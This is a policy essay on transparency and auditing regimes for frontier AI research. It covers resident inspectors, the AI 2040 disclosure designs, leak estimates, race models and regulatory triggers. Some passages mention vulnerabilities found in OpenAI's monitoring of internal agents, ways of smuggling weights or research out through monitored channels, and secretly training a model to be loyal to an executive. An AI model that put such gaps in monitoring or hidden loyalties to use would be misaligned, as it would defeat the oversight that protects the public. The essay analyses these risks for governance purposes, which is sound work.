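*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels that would make such differences easier to compare. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can't replace auditing, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Although no outsider had looked more closely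 at the question before, METR's eleven-week visit would probably belong near the bottom of this scale, because it ended on a fixed date and depended on records that Anthropic chose to share.

A short visit also makes it hard to check what happens afterwards. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. An auditor who stayed at the company could have repeated the tests to check the fixes.

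### Inspectors who stay

Nuclear power regulation is the clearest model for permanent access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. Federal rules require the plant to give them office space and immediate access, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors can watch routine work and follow up on repairs, and they don't need the owner's permission to come back. The commission publishes most of their findings but withholds sensitive security information.

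Bank regulators also keep teams of examiners working on the largest American banks all year, but most of the findings stay confidential because news of a poor rating could start a run on a bank. Publishing detailed findings about an AI company could also do harm, so resident inspectors there could work more like bank examiners. They would read everything that Anthropic redacted, report it to the regulator, and publish only their conclusions and a few figures that don't reveal methods.

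Banking also shows how such inspectors can fail. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from David Beim, a finance professor, who found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them in time. Because the findings were secret, depositors and outside analysts couldn't press for faster action.

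For AI, a resident inspector could collect the research indicators directly, record when staff start using each new model, and plant flaws to test the company's checks. This would also reduce the reporting delay, because the inspector wouldn't need a new agreement for every review. Keeping a team the size of METR's at five companies all year would take only about a dozen people for this one question, though covering security and other risks would require more.

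Finding a dozen qualified inspectors would be harder, because they would have to understand frontier research well enough to notice a misleading chart, and anyone who can do that could probably earn far more at the company under inspection. The job offer to a member of METR's team shows that this conflict can arise even during a short visit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long inspectors stay at one plant so that they don't become too close to its staff. An AI regulator could do the same and also bar inspectors from joining any frontier developer for a year or two after they leave. The ban would make recruitment harder still, but without it an inspector could go straight to a rival and take along the methods that the redactions were meant to protect.

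## Deciding who sees the research: four designs from AI 2040

Resident inspectors could read everything that Anthropic redacted, but everyone else would still have to trust the inspectors' conclusions. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends letting almost anyone see the research itself. It compares four designs, ranging from near-total publication to a ban on large-scale AI research. The AI Futures Project accepts that publication would help hidden projects, but worries more that governments will regulate AI badly if few people can see the evidence.

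The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for its scenario AI 2027, which Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's AI 2040 is also a scenario, but its main branch, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In Plan A, the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, said its first principle is buying time and its second is total research transparency. Companies would publish how they train their models, but customers' use of the models would stay private.

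### Who would see what

All four designs must let the American and Chinese governments check how the other country uses its compute, keep model weights safe even from state hackers, and still let the public use frontier models. The designs differ in who can see how companies build those models.

Under total research transparency, nearly everything about frontier research would be public, including algorithms, code and documentation. The weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items would stay in the data centre, where even a company's own researchers couldn't view them directly.

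Filtered transparency would put the researchers and their chips inside a guarded boundary. American and Chinese auditors would work there too, with enough access to check that companies followed the rules. Three things could leave: finished models going to the data centres that serve customers, reports that both governments had approved, and the researchers themselves. Depending on how much the governments redacted, the public could learn anything from almost nothing about methods to almost as much as under total research transparency.

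Algorithmic security would also stop researchers and auditors from leaving or sending information out, because people can memorise a good algorithm and even a filtered report could contain a hidden copy of part of the weights. Finished models could still be sent out. Governments would have to trust auditors who could tell them very little about what they had seen.

Plan S, an alternative to the main scenario, would ban compute-intensive AI research, leaving no such research to disclose. Governments would enforce the ban through physical inspections and declarations of computing power, without looking at anyone's algorithms. The main scenario also includes a shutdown of about six months in 2029.

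| Design | Who sees new methods | What stays inside | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone, almost immediately | Weights, much of the training data, some settings | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside, plus readers of redacted reports | Most code, logs and experiments | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only researchers and auditors confined to the site | Everything except finished models | 14% |
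| Ban on compute-intensive research | Nobody, since large-scale research stops | Nothing new | Not applicable |

### How total research transparency would work

Total research transparency depends on separating two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers. Anyone can send requests to these models, but only their verified outputs can leave the data centre. Research data centres hold everything a company needs to train a new model, so an intelligence explosion could start there. Technology companies would still own them, but several companies would share each campus. American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure each company logged its work.

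The information would go into three databases:

- An opaque internal database holds the weights, the activations (numbers a model computes as it runs), some training data and some settings. No person can look at it directly.
- A transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI agents. People can read it directly only if they are on the campus.
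- A public database records everything that enters or leaves the campus, including what researchers do there remotely and what members of the public ask for. Anyone can read it.

People outside the campus could request an item from the transparent internal database, or have an AI system search it and write a short report. The item or report would go into the public database, where everyone could read it. Information could leave the campus at only about one megabyte per second, and people would bid for that capacity in a continuous auction.

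The cap is useful because weights take up far more data than ideas do. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take nearly 12 days to send out at one megabyte a second, even if the channel carried nothing else. A thief who could hide data in only 1% of the traffic would need more than three years. The code for a new training method might fit into a few megabytes and be sent out within seconds, which is why the AI Futures Project expects almost all algorithms to become public immediately.

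These figures also suggest the cap would have to tighten over time. If better methods produced an equally capable model a tenth of the size, the same thief would need less than four months to steal it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong post wanted a measured upper bound on how much hidden data the monitored channels could carry. That seems reasonable to ask for before relying on the cap, particularly since, according to a footnote in the plan, a cheat could hide research in those channels.

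The public could see almost any part of the research, but nowhere near all of it. A megabyte a second is roughly 20 billion tokens of text a day, while OpenAI alone could already generate about 10 trillion a day. What became public would therefore depend on what people asked for and could pay for. The auction might not serve scrutiny well. Because the winner pays for information that everyone then gets free, academics might wait for someone else to pay. A company could also outbid its critics to delay an embarrassing request. Reserving some capacity for safety researchers would help with both problems.

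Anyone could also buy computing time on the campus and get the same access to frontier development as a company's own researchers. They could run experiments on a half-trained model, monitor its training, or ask an AI system to analyse the results.

The rules for using finished models would depend on how dangerous the use was. AI systems that do AI research would run inside the research campus under strict controls. Systems that build robots or chips, or do research relevant to engineered pandemics, would run in inference data centres that logged their work. Guards would physically carry those logs to the research campus for safety researchers to study. For most other uses, such as chatbots or legal work, a provider would be allowed to keep no records, but only if the model was behind the frontier.

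### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project calls its leak estimates very rough and says it has no security expertise. The estimates depend on how much algorithmic progress consists of ideas that spread easily. A new model architecture can fit in a short document, but a huge library of training tasks, or software designed around particular chips, is much harder to copy. This is why the project estimates that about a third of the progress doesn't spread even when nearly all research is public.

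Suppose, for example, that research makes training 1,000 times as efficient, and that the percentages apply to orders of magnitude. A hidden project that got everything that leaked would become about 100 times as efficient under total research transparency, 26 times under filtered transparency and 2.6 times under algorithmic security. Going from filtered to total transparency would make the hidden project about four times as efficient. That is a substantial drawback, but it is smaller than the tenfold difference between filtered transparency and algorithmic security.

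The estimates also leave out when the leaks happen. A method that leaks through a departing researcher two years late is much less useful to a hidden project than one that appears in a public database the same day, so two designs that eventually leak the same share of research could give that project very different chances of catching up. The AI Futures Project says it would welcome forecasts from security experts that include timing.

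Independent evidence suggests that algorithmic security would be extremely hard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, draws on a workshop and interviews with security experts and identifies 44 ways to steal or leak an insight. Companies can keep weights on a few servers, but insights are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. The report concludes that isolating them completely is "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible".

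Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection. At the highest, researchers work only in hardened facilities cut off from outside networks. They need security clearance, face travel restrictions and may have to live on site. Nobody can work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several. Even this level is meant to stop only most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The 14% estimate therefore depends on a degree of isolation that may be impossible to achieve.

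The lower levels are much more practical. The first two are mostly standard security practice. The third adds formal limits on who can see which insights, and resembles what defence contractors already do. Filtered transparency could use similar limits so that a researcher who left would know only part of a new method. That might reduce the leak to below 47%. Auditors would have to be exempt, though, because an auditor who saw only one part could miss how the parts worked together.

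### The case for letting outsiders look

The AI Futures Project's main argument concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. If research stays secret, a few officials have to judge these cases, and the only experts who know the latest facts work for the company under review. Showing the research to rival companies would help, because they would gladly point out a competitor's recklessness. But they would share its interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry, and the government would have to choose well which other experts to consult. If the research is public, officials can use analyses by people they would never have thought to ask.

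METR's experience with its Frontier Risk Report, for which several AI companies answered questions, shows how secrecy hinders risk assessment. METR had to justify in advance how each question bore on the risk from misaligned AI, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could redact their answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. When more people could join the discussion, they raised considerations the group hadn't thought of.

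The dispute between Tadepalli and METR over what sped up Anthropic's research is another example. Under total research transparency, anyone could have looked up how much compute Anthropic's experiments used. This wouldn't have settled everything, but outsiders could have argued about the evidence instead of how far to trust METR.

Openness would also let more people work on alignment. In 2026, most people qualified to do this research can't study the newest models from the inside, because they work at universities, nonprofits or companies behind the frontier. Selling them research compute would remove that barrier, but they would still have to pay for their experiments. OpenAI's median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in August 2026, or about $150,000 over a working year, not counting the cost of experiments. Without grants, most of the new access would probably go to people with rich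 employers.

Total research transparency would also make it harder to train a hidden aim into a model. A company could make a model secretly loyal to its chief executive, or a government could order the company to make it favour the ruling party. This is difficult to detect from the finished model, but transparency would create a record of every stage of training. A government couldn't easily hide its own interference either, unless the American and Chinese monitors cooperated to conceal it. However, some training data would stay in the opaque database, and bad training data is an obvious way to give a model a hidden aim, so the AI Futures Project goes too far in thinking that transparency would basically eliminate the threat. Public records would still make such a scheme much riskier for the people behind it.

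The same records would help courts and legislators supervise the regulator. If a company complained that officials were punishing it for political reasons, people could compare its conduct with that of its rivals.

### Leaks, research for show and opposition

The AI Futures Project accepts that hidden projects would benefit from published algorithms. Its main answer is to limit how many new algorithms companies develop, so that progress comes mostly from adding chips.

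Some LessWrong readers would rather keep the methods secret. One proposed admitting only researchers with security clearance and making it a serious crime to share advanced techniques, as the United States does with some nuclear research. The United States and China would each place officials in the other's laboratories. Another reader objected that both governments would then learn any extremely efficient method, and either could use it in secret. One of the plan's authors added that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks, but was open to them if there was enough political support.

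This disagreement depends largely on whether powerful AI will keep needing enormous numbers of chips. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, publication would do little to help a hidden project without a large data centre. But researchers may find methods that work well on a small scale. Under Plan A, anyone who found one in a research data centre would effectively have published it.

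Published methods could also make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, more dangerous, and nobody could recall either the methods or the models. Another reader therefore preferred a plan that governments could amend later. This is a good argument for increasing openness gradually, since a government can always publish more later. But waiting is also risky, because bad regulation could let through an unsafe system that does permanent damage.

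The AI Futures Project also worries about "safety theater", meaning safety research done for show. A company that tests its model for deception may find something embarrassing. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see the result, but if everyone could see it, the company might instead choose safety projects that were sure to look good. Public access to research compute would partly solve this, because critics could run the tests a company avoided. A regulator could also require certain tests, so that companies couldn't avoid bad results by not looking for them.

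Even full publication might overwhelm the people who have to act on it. One LessWrong commenter imagined an Indian company that improves its model with a new training dataset but publishes too little for anyone to reproduce the work. In this scenario, American officials are busy with complaints about bias, persuasion and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. By the time they raise the matter with India, other companies have copied the technique. The commenter doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. The plan's logs would contain more information than a research paper, but the example is still relevant because companies could keep some things private, including parts of their datasets.

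Political opposition may be the largest obstacle. Leading companies would lose valuable trade secrets, and the American government would give up part of its lead over China. Oza, a LessWrong user who thinks open algorithms, closed weights and monitored use are the right balance, asked how anyone could get the companies to cooperate. In the EA Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader thought much of the scenario was too strange to persuade policymakers. Vance's interest in *AI 2027* shows that a scenario can reach senior politicians, but asking companies to give up their secrets is a much bigger step than reading a scenario.

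### What could exist without a treaty

Total research transparency would be hard to justify in one country alone. If the United States required it without a treaty, Chinese developers would get American methods, but they wouldn't have to publish their own or limit how they used what they learned. Similarly, if only one country banned the research, it could continue elsewhere. The shared campuses need an agreement because American and Chinese auditors have to work in both countries' data centres.

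Filtered transparency fits national law much better. A government could station its own auditors at each company and publish reports with only the methods removed. It could also require companies to keep secure logs of every stage of training, which auditors or a court could search if they suspected a hidden aim. None of this would require a company to give its algorithms to a rival, and security at the practical RAND levels could protect those algorithms in the meantime.

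Outside researchers could also get some of the access that Plan A would sell. A law could require companies to let approved safety researchers run experiments on unreleased models inside the companies' systems, and public grants could pay for the compute. The researchers would have to keep the methods confidential, so the public would lose some of the scrutiny that makes total research transparency attractive. The researchers should at least be free to publish their conclusions about safety without the companies' permission.

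Another near-term policy on the AI Futures Project's list, which also needs no treaty, would limit how far a company's internal models can get ahead of its public ones. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong critique that is unsure about the plan's version of transparency, welcomes this measure. The limit would let outsiders test roughly the same capabilities the company uses for its own research, without the company having to publish the methods behind them. But it could push companies to release dangerous models sooner, so it would be safer to let them meet the limit by slowing internal use or by giving access only to vetted outsiders.

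## Judging whether publication weakens the race or speeds it up

If companies had to share their discoveries, they would gain less by making them first, so they might put less effort into automating AI research. But sharing would also make every company's research more productive. While AI products sell well, the second effect is probably larger for methods, so publishing methods without also limiting progress would probably speed up AI research. Publishing only how far each company has got is less likely to speed it up, and could help companies slow down together.

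### The argument that sharing removes the prize

The AI Futures Project argues that better algorithms are a company's main protection against its rivals. Total research transparency would remove both that protection and the reason to race for it.

In the project's example, a model that reasoned in numbers instead of readable text might be more capable but harder to monitor. Each company has a reason to try this if it suspects that others will. If all research were public, a company could see whether anyone else was trying, and would know that rivals would immediately share any gains it made. Under filtered transparency, rivals might never see the method, so the company could hope to keep its advantage. It would also have a reason to persuade officials that the technique was safe.

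Plan A in AI 2040 limits algorithmic progress directly and relies on the weaker incentive only as a backup.

Internal model transparency, a narrower proposal from September 2026, would require a company to serve a model to researchers at rival companies once it started using that model internally. The company could keep its code, data and training methods secret. It could also keep using the model for its own frontier research, which Jeremy Howard's similar proposal would not allow.

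Suppose Google DeepMind's Gemini earns an A for scientific research and a B− for coding. Anthropic concentrates on coding, gets Claude to an A−, and uses it to build a new Claude that earns an A+ for science, overtaking Gemini in DeepMind's speciality. But if DeepMind's researchers could use the same coding model, they could combine it with their better scientific data and build a better science model than Anthropic's. DeepMind would benefit from Anthropic's work on coding without paying for it, while Anthropic would have no access to DeepMind's data. Each company would therefore prefer to let someone else develop coding models, and the models that automate research would attract less investment.

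Companies value access to each other's models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool ahead of the GPT-5 launch.

A company could undermine the rule by giving rivals a weakened copy, or by charging so much that nobody used it. An inspector could run the same secret tests on both versions, and the law could cap the price at the cost of the computation. Because chips are scarce, the law would also have to set how much capacity rivals could use. It would be harder to stop a company from calling a model experimental while its staff used it every day, or to stop rivals from training their own models on the model's answers, which would give them much more than a research tool.

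The rule would also let safety teams at rival companies test models that outsiders can't reach now, such as the internal OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It would also make it harder for one company to get far ahead of the rest.

The proposal's author expects publication to speed up overall progress in the short term, because companies that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. With more companies near the frontier, a joint slowdown would also be harder to arrange. The American government doesn't yet have the technical capacity to check compliance. Companies would also still want better coding models, because customers pay a great deal for them, and this could defeat the purpose of the rule.

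### When automation pays without a lead

A simple example with made-up numbers shows why sales matter. Automating research costs a company 8, a secret lead over its rivals is worth 10, and sales of the resulting model bring in either 3 or 9. Full sharing makes the lead worth nothing.

| Sales | Gain under secrecy | Gain under full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 | 3 − 8 = −5 |
| 9 | 10 + 9 − 8 = 11 | 9 − 8 = 1 |

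With sales of 3, the company automates its research only if it can keep the results secret, but with sales of 9 it does so even if it has to share them. Sharing still reduces the gain from 11 to 1, so the company might spend less or move more slowly, but it no longer has a reason to stop.

Partial sharing would change the decision only if it were fairly thorough. With sales of 3, the company invests if it keeps more than half the value of its lead. If rivals normally took a year to catch up and the lead lost value evenly over that time, a rule that let them catch up in seven months wouldn't stop the investment, but one that let them catch up in five would.

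Free-riding would weaken the incentive further. With sales of 9, a company that waited for a rival to pay the 8 and share the result could gain up to 9 instead of 1, so both companies would prefer to wait. But if neither went first, each would give up a gain of 1, so one would probably go ahead eventually. Free-riding might therefore delay automated research without preventing it.

The example also leaves out how sharing affects sales. Under total research transparency, rivals could use the published methods to build similar models, which would push down prices. Under internal model transparency, rivals' researchers could use the model, but only its owner could sell it to the public. This would protect sales better and so discourage investment less.

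Even with identical methods, a company with more chips could train a larger model and serve more customers. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR staff member, similarly argues that much of America's lead over China comes from compute, which publishing algorithms wouldn't take away.

The case with high sales is probably closer to reality, because many customers are buying the same coding ability that automates AI research. According to Interconnects, many people still pay for the most intelligent model even though open models have improved, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Sharing would reduce that premium, but companies would still earn money by selling AI that can program.

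### Discoveries that reach every laboratory

Economists usually worry that companies do too little research. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow explained that knowledge is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. An inventor captures only part of the benefit, so competitive markets invest less in research than would be best for society. Sharing lets more people use each discovery but weakens the incentive to make new ones. Someone trying to slow down AI research would want the weaker incentive but not the wider use.

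In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen measured how much companies gain from each other's research. One company's research can help others that work on similar technology, but it can also take customers from companies that sell similar products. In data on American companies, the benefit was much larger than the harm, and the total return on research was at least twice what the investing company received. A lot of knowledge spread even though these companies had patents and trade secrets and no rule forced them to publish. Nobody has made the same measurement for frontier AI companies, but there is no obvious reason their discoveries would be less useful to each other.

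Another hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Five companies each make ten discoveries a year, of which five are the same at every company and five are unique. Full sharing would raise the number of discoveries each company can build on from ten to 30, made up of the five common ones and all 25 unique ones. Sharing would then slow progress only if it made the companies cut their research by more than two-thirds.

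The result depends heavily on how much the companies' secrets overlap. If they had nine of their ten discoveries in common, sharing would give each company only 14, and a cut of about 29% would be enough to slow progress. Fist and colleagues think most frontier developers already know the general technical facts, which suggests a large overlap. Confirming this would require comparing the companies' unpublished work.

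Sharing would also keep companies from repeating each other's experiments, an effect the example leaves out. Less duplication across the industry could raise λ in the growth equation and therefore r, the returns to research effort. Sharing could then make an intelligence explosion more likely as well as faster.

### Race models and knowledge of rivals' progress

A transparency regime could also show companies their rivals' progress without revealing any methods. Formal models of technology races produce conflicting results on whether this would be dangerous, mainly because their assumptions differ about luck and about whether companies can respond to each other.

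Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu).
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
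- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable one wins. Its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, for example, the winner's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

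Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader cuts precautions if the second team is close behind. But if enmity between teams and the maximum capability are both low, publishing everyone's capability is safer than having each team know only its own.

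More competitors also make public information more dangerous. With the figures in the first column, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. This supports the worry that internal model transparency would bring companies back into the race.

The model doesn't cover shared methods, but its formula suggests how sharing might affect the leader's caution. Sharing would shrink the leader's lead, Δ, which on its own would make the leader less careful. It might also lower e, which measures how much losing matters, because the winner would have to share. The leader would become more careful only if e fell proportionally more than Δ. Total research transparency might achieve that if companies trusted it to last, but occasional leaks of methods would shrink the lead without making losing matter less.

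Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In their model, the chance that a state with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ is:

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is decisiveness, which measures how reliably the better performer wins. A competitor with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and over 99% if m is 60.

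States compete less when published capabilities show that they are far apart, but cut safety to win when they learn that they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) is high, meaning that the outcome depends more on capability than on luck. In the illustrated case, the switch happens at an m of about 6. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting precautions, even against a close rival.

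Cold War history illustrates how publication could either weaken a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them rapidly. In 1961, Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had only four. Accurate figures might have calmed that race. By contrast, the public launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed American leaders that they were a close second, and they sped up their own programme. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because many other things also influenced both decisions.

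If a small lead in automated research could grow into an overwhelming one, being ahead would become more decisive as an intelligence explosion approached. On this model, publishing progress levels would be fairly safe early on and become riskier just when the public most needed to know them.

### Being able to see a rival slow down

In both models, a race is a single contest in which nobody can wait to see what the others do. Information is more useful if companies can slow down and check that their rivals have done the same.

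In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the companies could develop AI. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can sometimes keep to the pace of safety research because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too.

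In one version, new models stay hidden inside a company for a fixed time before release. If the risk is low, the companies can't sustain the slower pace even when this delay is brief, and if the risk is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough, because otherwise a company could speed up secretly and build a large lead before its rival noticed. This is a good argument for showing companies each other's internal progress, but transparency wouldn't guarantee restraint, because racing remains a possible outcome at every delay.

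Faster information can also discourage companies from stopping early. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider companies that can stop permanently but aren't sure their rival is rational enough to stop too. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both may continue until disaster. If it travels somewhat faster, each may wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can therefore make an early stop harder to sustain, until detection is fast enough to make stopping early worthwhile again. An agreement to stop on the same day would reduce this problem, though each company would still need to see that the other had stopped.

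### Publishing progress levels without methods

Publishing measures of progress, such as a model's time horizon or how fast training efficiency is rising, would help rivals much less than publishing the methods behind that progress, but it could still make them hurry.

Nick Bostrom drew similar distinctions in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about safety measures and developers' goals was probably beneficial, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race around the arrival of advanced AI. A company with rivals just behind it may not be able to adopt a safety measure that delays it by a few months, even if it could with a comfortable lead.

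News of progress can set off a race by itself. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, points to OpenAI's own account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Rumours of a breakthrough outside the company suggested that the problem might be within reach, and that was enough for OpenAI to start a targeted effort within days.

Safety warnings can also speed up the race. In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability can publish the evidence. This helps others defend against the capability, but it also suggests that the laboratory is advanced, so a rival may speed up. Laboratories with more to lose from that response stay silent more often. Rewarding laboratories for warnings produces more of them, but also makes rivals more likely to respond to each one. When rivals respond to only some warnings, doubling a laboratory's total benefit from reporting doubles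 both the number of warnings and the chance that each provokes a rival, so rivals speed up four times as often. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can make each public warning less likely to provoke a rival.

Requiring companies to publish figures would stop a leading company from hiding its position by staying silent, but it would also show laggards how far behind they were. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led people to make unsafe choices in a game where they chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A short game can't show how a company's board would behave, but the result is a reason to be careful with public rankings.

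Publishing methods would help those laggards catch up, but that wouldn't necessarily make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so sharing methods would increase the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model as showing that a larger gap is more dangerous when enmity is high, so sharing might reduce the danger between bitter rivals.

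A leader could instead share discoveries only with rivals that accept certain conditions. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a deal in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. For example, an AI company could offer its safety methods to rivals that agree not to automate certain research. This seems better than unconditional publication because the rivals have to give something up to get the methods.

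The models also suggest that disclosure rules should differ by reader. Companies that have agreed to slow down need prompt figures to see whether the others are complying, but companies outside the agreement could use the same figures to decide when to race. A regulator could therefore send current progress levels to companies that had accepted a limit and publish rounded or delayed figures for everyone else. That would give companies a modest reason to join an agreement, although the current figures would probably leak.

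### What secrecy still protects

The gap between open-weight models and the strongest closed ones, which are available only through their owners, gives some idea of how long a secret lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

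The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew over the next month because no better open model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Other measures give a slightly larger gap for the best open models. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's task lengths to estimate a gap of about 4.4 months, so closed models can manage tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones.

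These figures compare public models, but as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a company had used Fable 5.1 internally for two months before release, its lead over Kimi would have been about five months.

Companies can release a model's weights without publishing the methods used to train it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. So followers are catching up within months even though leading companies keep most of their methods secret. They may be relying on their own discoveries, published research, former employees of other companies or training on better models' answers, but it's impossible to tell from the lag how much each contributes.

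Releasing a model's weights can make commercial sense for some companies behind the frontier. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand. Releasing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own chips, which would spread it much further. A company with the best model has less reason to do this, so outsiders can learn little about the frontier from voluntary releases.

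If rivals can match a company's results within about three months anyway, compulsory publication would take away only a short lead, so it would weaken the incentive to race only slightly. It would also spread methods only a few months sooner, so the extra progress might be small. Both effects would be larger if companies were hiding models much better than the ones they release.

A three-month lead could become much more valuable if research accelerated. In the 17-month example, software quality grows about 1.6-fold in the first three months and about 14-fold in the last three. A company racing to automate its research may care much more about its later lead than its present one. A publication rule would weaken its incentive to race only if the company believed that it and its rivals would still have to share their methods when those methods were most valuable. If it expected the government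 to abandon the rule once research accelerated, it would still have a strong reason to race.

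## Connecting what is seen to a limit

A report on automated research won't slow that research unless someone has the power, duty and motive to act on it. In late 2026, no American or European official had a clear duty to respond to evidence that AI research was accelerating. The companies had set their own thresholds, but they also judged whether they had crossed them and could rewrite them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported transparency laws for years as a way to keep options open, but by June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such steps "are not enough" (Amodei, 2026).

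### From a figure to an order

Four things have to happen before a measurement of research pace slows a company down. Someone takes the measurement, it reaches a level that people agreed on beforehand, a named person decides what to do, and someone makes the company comply.

The measurement may be too uncertain to show whether research has reached the trigger. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, for example, had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the law required a pause at a 2-fold speed-up and officials waited until the whole interval was above 2, an estimate with the same proportional error would have to reach about 2.5. If they acted once the top of the interval passed 2, an estimate of about 1.4 would be enough. Waiting would let research accelerate much further, but acting at 1.4 would cause many false alarms. A sensible compromise is to require a less burdensome step,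 such as an outside audit, at the early signal and a pause only at a stronger one.

Officials can easily put off the decision, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did. If research continues until someone objects, delay favours the company. A slow regulator does less damage if the company must stop expanding automated research at the trigger until someone clears it, but could then hold up harmless work for months.

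Enforcement requires more than a fine, because $1 million would hardly deter a company that expected to win the race. Chan and colleagues suggest working with data centre operators to develop ways to pause specific research workloads. If the company refused to comply, officials could then act through the operators, who control the chips.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for automated AI research in their safety frameworks, but they define them very differently.

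Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model reached the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher or dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. A March 2025 revision split these into two levels. If a model reached the lower one, Anthropic had to protect the model weights better and argue in writing that it had made the risks from misalignment acceptably low. By July 2026, the early-warning threshold was a doubling of overall progress, plausibly caused by AI.

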